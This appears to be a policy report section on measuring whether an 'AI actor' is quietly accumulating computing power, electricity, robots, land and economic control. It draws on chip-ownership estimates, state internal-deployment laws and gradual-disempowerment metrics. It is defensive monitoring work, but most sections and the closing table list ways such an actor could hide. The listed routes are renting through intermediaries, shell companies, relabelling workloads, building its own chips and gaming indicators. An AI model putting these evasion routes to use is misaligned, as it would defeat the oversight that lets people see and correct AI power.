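Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 25% of all capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many operations each can perform per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents.

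Nobody publishes a complete list of who owns these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates the number of chips from chip companies' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. This method can also cover chips that a company designs for itself. Google's own designs provide about three quarters of its computing, and Epoch AI can estimate their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. If an actor both designed and manufactured its own chips, there would be no supplier revenue on which to base an estimate.

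Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, while Google rents out many of its chips or uses them for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five American developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, millions of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
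| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often infers the number from power capacity or spending. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that this involves some guesswork. The estimated range for Google DeepMind is especially wide because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other uses.

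An actor could hide some of its computing by renting from several cloud companies or by sharing ownership of data centres through joint ventures. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch groups the owners of a significant minority of the world's computing as "Other". The five developers in the table attract the most attention, but together they used about 6 million H100s, well under half of the world's AI computing.

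The estimates for December 2025 came out in September 2026. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and at that pace it would have grown about 2.6-fold by the time the estimates came out. Chip makers and cloud companies know what they have delivered and to whom, so they could report much sooner if a law required it.

### Electricity

Computing uses electricity whether or not a company sells the result, which is why Korinek and McKelvey based their estimate of AI output on it. Utilities know how much each customer uses, but they seldom publish it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time:

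| End of year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power capacity, gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Estimated computing, H100s | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.7 million |

Epoch AI calculates the second row from the first, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. Power grew more than ninefold in two years, but computing grew 17-fold because newer chips do more with each watt. Someone who watched only electricity would have missed almost half the increase, along with any improvement in the models.

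An electricity meter identifies whoever pays the bill, which may be a landlord rather than the company whose models are running. If the actor owned its power stations, as in the scenario, there might be no bill. But the turbines, power lines and cooling equipment a company needs to run its chips are far harder to conceal than what the chips are doing. A supply of 1.9 gigawatts is enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat.

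### Chip and robot production

Advanced chips are unusually easy to monitor at the factory because so few companies can make them. Anyone building a plant for such chips would appear in the order book of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print them, well before the plant produced any. TSMC's customer list is less revealing because its chips often pass through designers such as Nvidia and then server makers before reaching their final owner. An actor could use these intermediaries to hide its purchases, or develop its own way of printing chips.

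Robots have no comparable bottleneck. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, compiles yearly robot counts mainly from manufacturers' reports, so it could miss robots that a company builds for itself. The count would also be a poor measure of what the robots can do, since a software update might double their usefulness overnight. The actor would still leave purchase records for as long as it had to buy motors, gears and sensors.

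### Night-time lights as a test

Researchers have already used physical indicators to show that governments exaggerated their economic growth. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) compared satellite measurements of night-time light with the GDP of 188 countries. When a country's night-time light grew by an extra 10%, its GDP typically grew by about an extra 3%.

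Lights are a noisy measure of growth, so the three economists combined them with official figures. For countries with poor statistics, the best estimate gave roughly equal weight to official growth and growth predicted from lights. If such a country reported growth of 6% and its lights implied 2%, the estimate would be about 4%. Some combined estimates differed from official growth by up to three percentage points a year.

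Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night-time lights to look for deliberate distortion in GDP figures. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies, which suggests that they overstate annual growth by about 35%. Where a democracy would report 3%, an autocracy would report about 4%. The gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, so it is less likely that autocracies simply use light differently.

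These studies are good evidence that a physical measure can expose a distorted economic one if the people reporting the economic figure do not control the physical one. Counting weapons gave the CIA a similar check on Soviet budgets. An AI actor would probably understate its output instead of exaggerating it, so the warning sign would be physical activity growing faster than recorded value.

However, Martínez's result is an average over many countries and years. A similar gap in one company's figures might have an innocent explanation, such as a new data centre that has not found customers yet. Lights would also be a poor way to monitor an AI actor, because they mostly show where people live and work. Robots can work in the dark, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city may barely be visible at night, so heat and electricity use would be better measures.

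### The computing a company keeps for itself

The share of computing that a company does not sell can fall while its hidden activity grows, so the share is an unreliable measure of that activity. About 69% of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went to research and training. Epoch AI estimates that the split between research and serving users was roughly even in 2025. Applying those shares to OpenAI's capacity at the end of each year implies that its computing for research more than tripled, from about 270,000 H100s in 2024 to 870,000 in 2025, even though research's share fell.

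The amount is therefore the better indicator, but only the company and, to some extent, its cloud providers know it. A company could reduce the recorded amount by "selling" computing to its own subsidiaries, so the count would have to include the whole corporate group. It could also label routine operations as research, which is why Dean and Larsen want auditors to check a log of all workloads.

### Reports on models used in-house

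Developers normally use their best models themselves before anyone else can. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. They expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because doing so would help competitors. If the delay between a company's internal use and release grows, the company could be keeping an advantage to itself, though it might also be doing more safety testing.

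American states have begun to require reports on internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally and to send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes a nearly identical duty and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted an oversight law for advanced AI.

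These laws would give limited help in detecting an AI actor because they are designed to prevent disasters. California and New York define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company that used its models to build robots could truthfully report that it foresaw no such incident.

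The duty also applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company in the scenario sells so little that it could in principle stay below the threshold while using more chips than OpenAI. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year from 2027, so it could recommend a threshold based on computing instead.

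Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify other weaknesses. Neither state defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside a company, and neither can independently verify the summaries. Regulators do not receive the underlying test data. By contrast, American nuclear plants have inspectors on site who can see monitoring data in real time.

European rules come closer to recording economic use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the underlying law covers models used only inside the company that built them. A developer might avoid the duty by not signing the code and arguing that the law does not apply.

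A growing number of proposals call for wider disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that reporting on internal deployments has no standard procedure, and recommends that reports cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

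*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors with access to a company's systems could check how much computing power the company uses internally and for what. This is not an ordinary safety question, so someone would have to ask them to check it.

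### Measures of human control

Chip counts cannot show whether people still decide what the chips do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, without any AI system seizing power, as companies and governments find AI cheaper or more effective than people. It warns that rapid GDP growth could hide this loss, because people might get richer while controlling a shrinking share of resources. The paper proposes several new measures to detect the loss, but concedes that there is often no external standard to compare them with.

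One proposal is to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. Today income from AI counts mostly as profit, along with income from office buildings and brands. Separating it requires choosing how to measure what AI has earned. The law firm in the earlier example collected 100 in fees and paid 10 for AI that replaced 40 in wages. AI's share of the fees was 10% if measured by what the firm paid, but 40% if measured by the wages AI replaced. Statistical offices and tax authorities hold some of the data, but the result would describe the whole economy and not any one owner. An actor could also lower its contribution to the measured share by cutting the price it charges for AI or by reporting the income as a return on buildings.

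Shares of GDP that are already measured provide a cruder version of the same signal. Kulveit and colleagues note that American consumer spending has stayed at around 70% of GDP and labour's share at around 60%. In the earlier example, the company whose capital doubles every year would make $8 trillion of equipment for itself in 2030, on top of the $30 trillion produced by the rest of the economy. Consumer spending would fall from 70% to 55% of GDP and labour's share from 60% to 47%, even though consumer spending and labour income had not fallen in dollars. But both shares would barely change if statisticians valued the equipment at close to nothing.

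Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. This addresses a gap in ownership registers, which cannot show that many firms follow the same AI system. If each firm named the system it relied on, the figures might show that one developer's model was directing much of an industry.

It is hard to tell whether a person or an AI system made a decision. If an AI system recommends 1,000 purchases and a manager approves 998 of them, the company can report that a human made every decision. It would be more informative to measure how often people overrule the system and how long they spend on each case. Yet a low rate of overruling might only mean that the recommendations were good. The companies that hold these records could also distort them by having employees click "approve".

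Another proposed measure, unsupervised AI spending, is easier to define. It is the money that AI systems spend without a person approving the payment. Banks and payment companies could total it by account holder if AI systems had to identify themselves when they paid. Any approval threshold would have to be set carefully, because an AI system allowed to make payments below $1,000 without approval could spend $5 million through 10,000 payments of $500. The measure's main weakness is that it covers only payments. A self-sufficient actor makes few of them, and its most important decisions would be about moving robots and computing between its own branches.

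### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index, a 2025 proposal, treats power as a relation between two parties instead of a quantity one party has. For each pair, it would describe the resources one party could use against the other, how it could use them, and which of the other's actions it could affect and by how much. It would also describe what each side would give up when one exerts influence and the other complies.

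If an AI company has power over a hospital, the resources might be its models and data centres, and the means might be a threat to withdraw access to them. The affected actions could include which suppliers the hospital uses or whether it supports a new regulation. This description fits the ability to impose losses much better than any measure of size does.

The index does not exist yet. Its designers would choose the indicators through the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The starting categories are academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. The first version might therefore show that technology companies were gaining power without showing which ones, though the designers allow for dividing the sector into individual companies.

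Expert judgement can cover things that no statistical office measures, such as whether officials are afraid of a supplier. But the panel would include people from technology companies, and an actor could influence experts through funding, jobs or access to its models. Experts also cannot assess a dependence that both sides keep secret.

### Who owns land, energy and firms

An actor needs land and power before it can run factories, so property and energy records could give years of warning. Land registries record who owns each site, energy agencies list large power stations, and company registers show who owns the firms named in those records. Together, these records could show that a site in one country and a generator in another have the same owner, if the company registers identified the real owner behind each firm.

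In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a federal requirement to report their real owners. The RAISE Act partly fills this gap for AI. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to list all the names under which they do business. Privately held developers must also name everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the previous five years.

This is probably the most useful provision in current law for identifying an actor, but it has gaps. If 21 investors owned equal shares of a developer, each would hold less than 5% and none would have to be listed. The law treats people who act together as one person, but officials would first have to discover that they were acting together. For a publicly traded developer the threshold is 50%, though American securities law separately requires disclosure at 5%. The New York list also covers only the developer's owners,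 not its land, power stations or suppliers. Filing false information may cost a company far less than it gains by hiding an owner.

### Dashboards

A dashboard would let officials see how several indicators move together. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) proposes one that links AI capability, deployment, the location of profits, market concentration, tax revenue, effects on workers and infrastructure costs. It is meant to show when governments could use the profits from AI to pay for broad public benefits, but much of it would also help to detect an AI actor.

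Nayebi assigns each series to an agency. Statistical offices and independent evaluators would jointly estimate how productive AI is and how much work it can automate. Tax authorities would publish the share of AI profits that the public receives, competition authorities would track concentration, and labour agencies would measure gains to workers. Tax authorities would need separate figures for domestic AI revenue, cloud payments, royalties and profits booked through related companies. These figures could expose a group using internal prices to move its output around.

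Each series would have its own margin of error, and different combinations would call for different responses. Nayebi rejects a single score, for good reason. Suppose an index combined just two measures for two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing | 30% | 10% |
| Share of AI sales | 5% | 35% |
| Score with equal weights | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Score with two-thirds of the weight on computing | 21.7 | 18.3 |

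Company B ranks first with equal weights and Company A ranks first with the other weights, and no fact about either company settles which weights are right. The averages also hide that Company A has 30% of the computing but only 5% of the sales, which is the most suspicious thing in the table. Company A may be a research company with no product yet, or may be using its chips for something it has not disclosed. A dashboard that showed the two figures separately would at least prompt an official to ask about the gap.

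Nayebi's version would miss this example because it measures concentration by market share and does not track computing power by owner. Adding that data would be the most valuable change for detecting an AI actor.

### When the actor knows what others are watching

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to change it. Night-time lights were informative partly because no government was trying to make its country look brighter from space. By contrast, after the United States restricted exports of AI chips above certain performance levels, Nvidia designed chips that complied, such as the H800 and H20. A reporting duty based on chip performance, revenue or the size of a training run would encourage companies to avoid it in similar ways.

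Using several indicators from different sources makes concealment harder. A company can fairly easily relabel a workload or split its revenue between subsidiaries, but it is harder to make a chip supplier, a utility, a land registry and a tax authority all record the same false information. This safeguard weakens as the actor takes over its suppliers, because it then writes more of the records itself. It also fails within a country whose government is the actor, and outsiders would then have to rely on satellites, trade records and intelligence.

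Disclosure also creates risks. A detailed list of data centres and their power supplies would help saboteurs, and a log of research workloads would reveal to competitors what a company is working on. Both state laws therefore let developers redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, and both keep the reports on internal use confidential. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers put their defences against disloyal employees in a confidential annex.

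The public cannot check figures that are kept secret, a problem that statistical offices already have. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each large owner's total computing and power capacity, and let regulators and auditors inspect locations and workloads in confidence. Competitors already estimate most of what the totals would reveal. Unlike survey answers given to a statistical office, the confidential information would have to be available to officials with the power to act on it.

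The table compares the indicators. It leaves out AI GDP and satellite accounts, which describe a whole sector, and measures of dependence, which require data on how easily customers could switch.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | Does it identify the actor? | How the actor could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing by owner | Capacity for AI work | Chip makers, cloud companies, Epoch AI (estimates) | Yes, if it buys chips openly | Rent through others, use joint ventures, make its own chips |
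| Electricity use | Scale of computing and industry | Utilities, grid operators | Sometimes; the customer may be a landlord | Generate its own power |
| Chip production | Future computing capacity | TSMC, ASML and other suppliers | Yes, for direct customers | Buy through intermediaries, develop its own machines |
| Robot production | Capacity for physical work | Robot makers, industry bodies | Rarely | Build its own robots and parts |
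| Night-time lights | Human activity in a place | Satellite operators | No | Work in the dark |
| Computing kept in-house | Unsold AI activity | The company, partly its cloud providers | Yes | Relabel workloads, "sell" to subsidiaries |
| Reports on in-house models | Risk of catastrophic incidents | State regulators, in confidence | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Keep revenue low, report selectively |
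| AI share of GDP | Income from AI | Statistical offices, tax authorities (in part) | No | Charge less for AI, book income as something else |
| Decisions made mainly by AI | Loss of human control | Companies | Only if they name the AI system | Have employees approve everything |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Money that AI controls | Banks, payment companies | Yes, if AI payments carry a label | Add token approvals, avoid payments |
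| AI Power Disparity Index | Power of one party over another | Nobody yet; expert panels | Only if it lists companies separately | Influence the experts |
| Ownership registers | Control of land, energy and firms | Land, energy and company registries | Yes, if they list real owners | Use shell companies, small stakes or contracts |
| Nayebi's dashboard | Capability, profits and concentration together | Several agencies | Not without figures by owner | Distort several series consistently |
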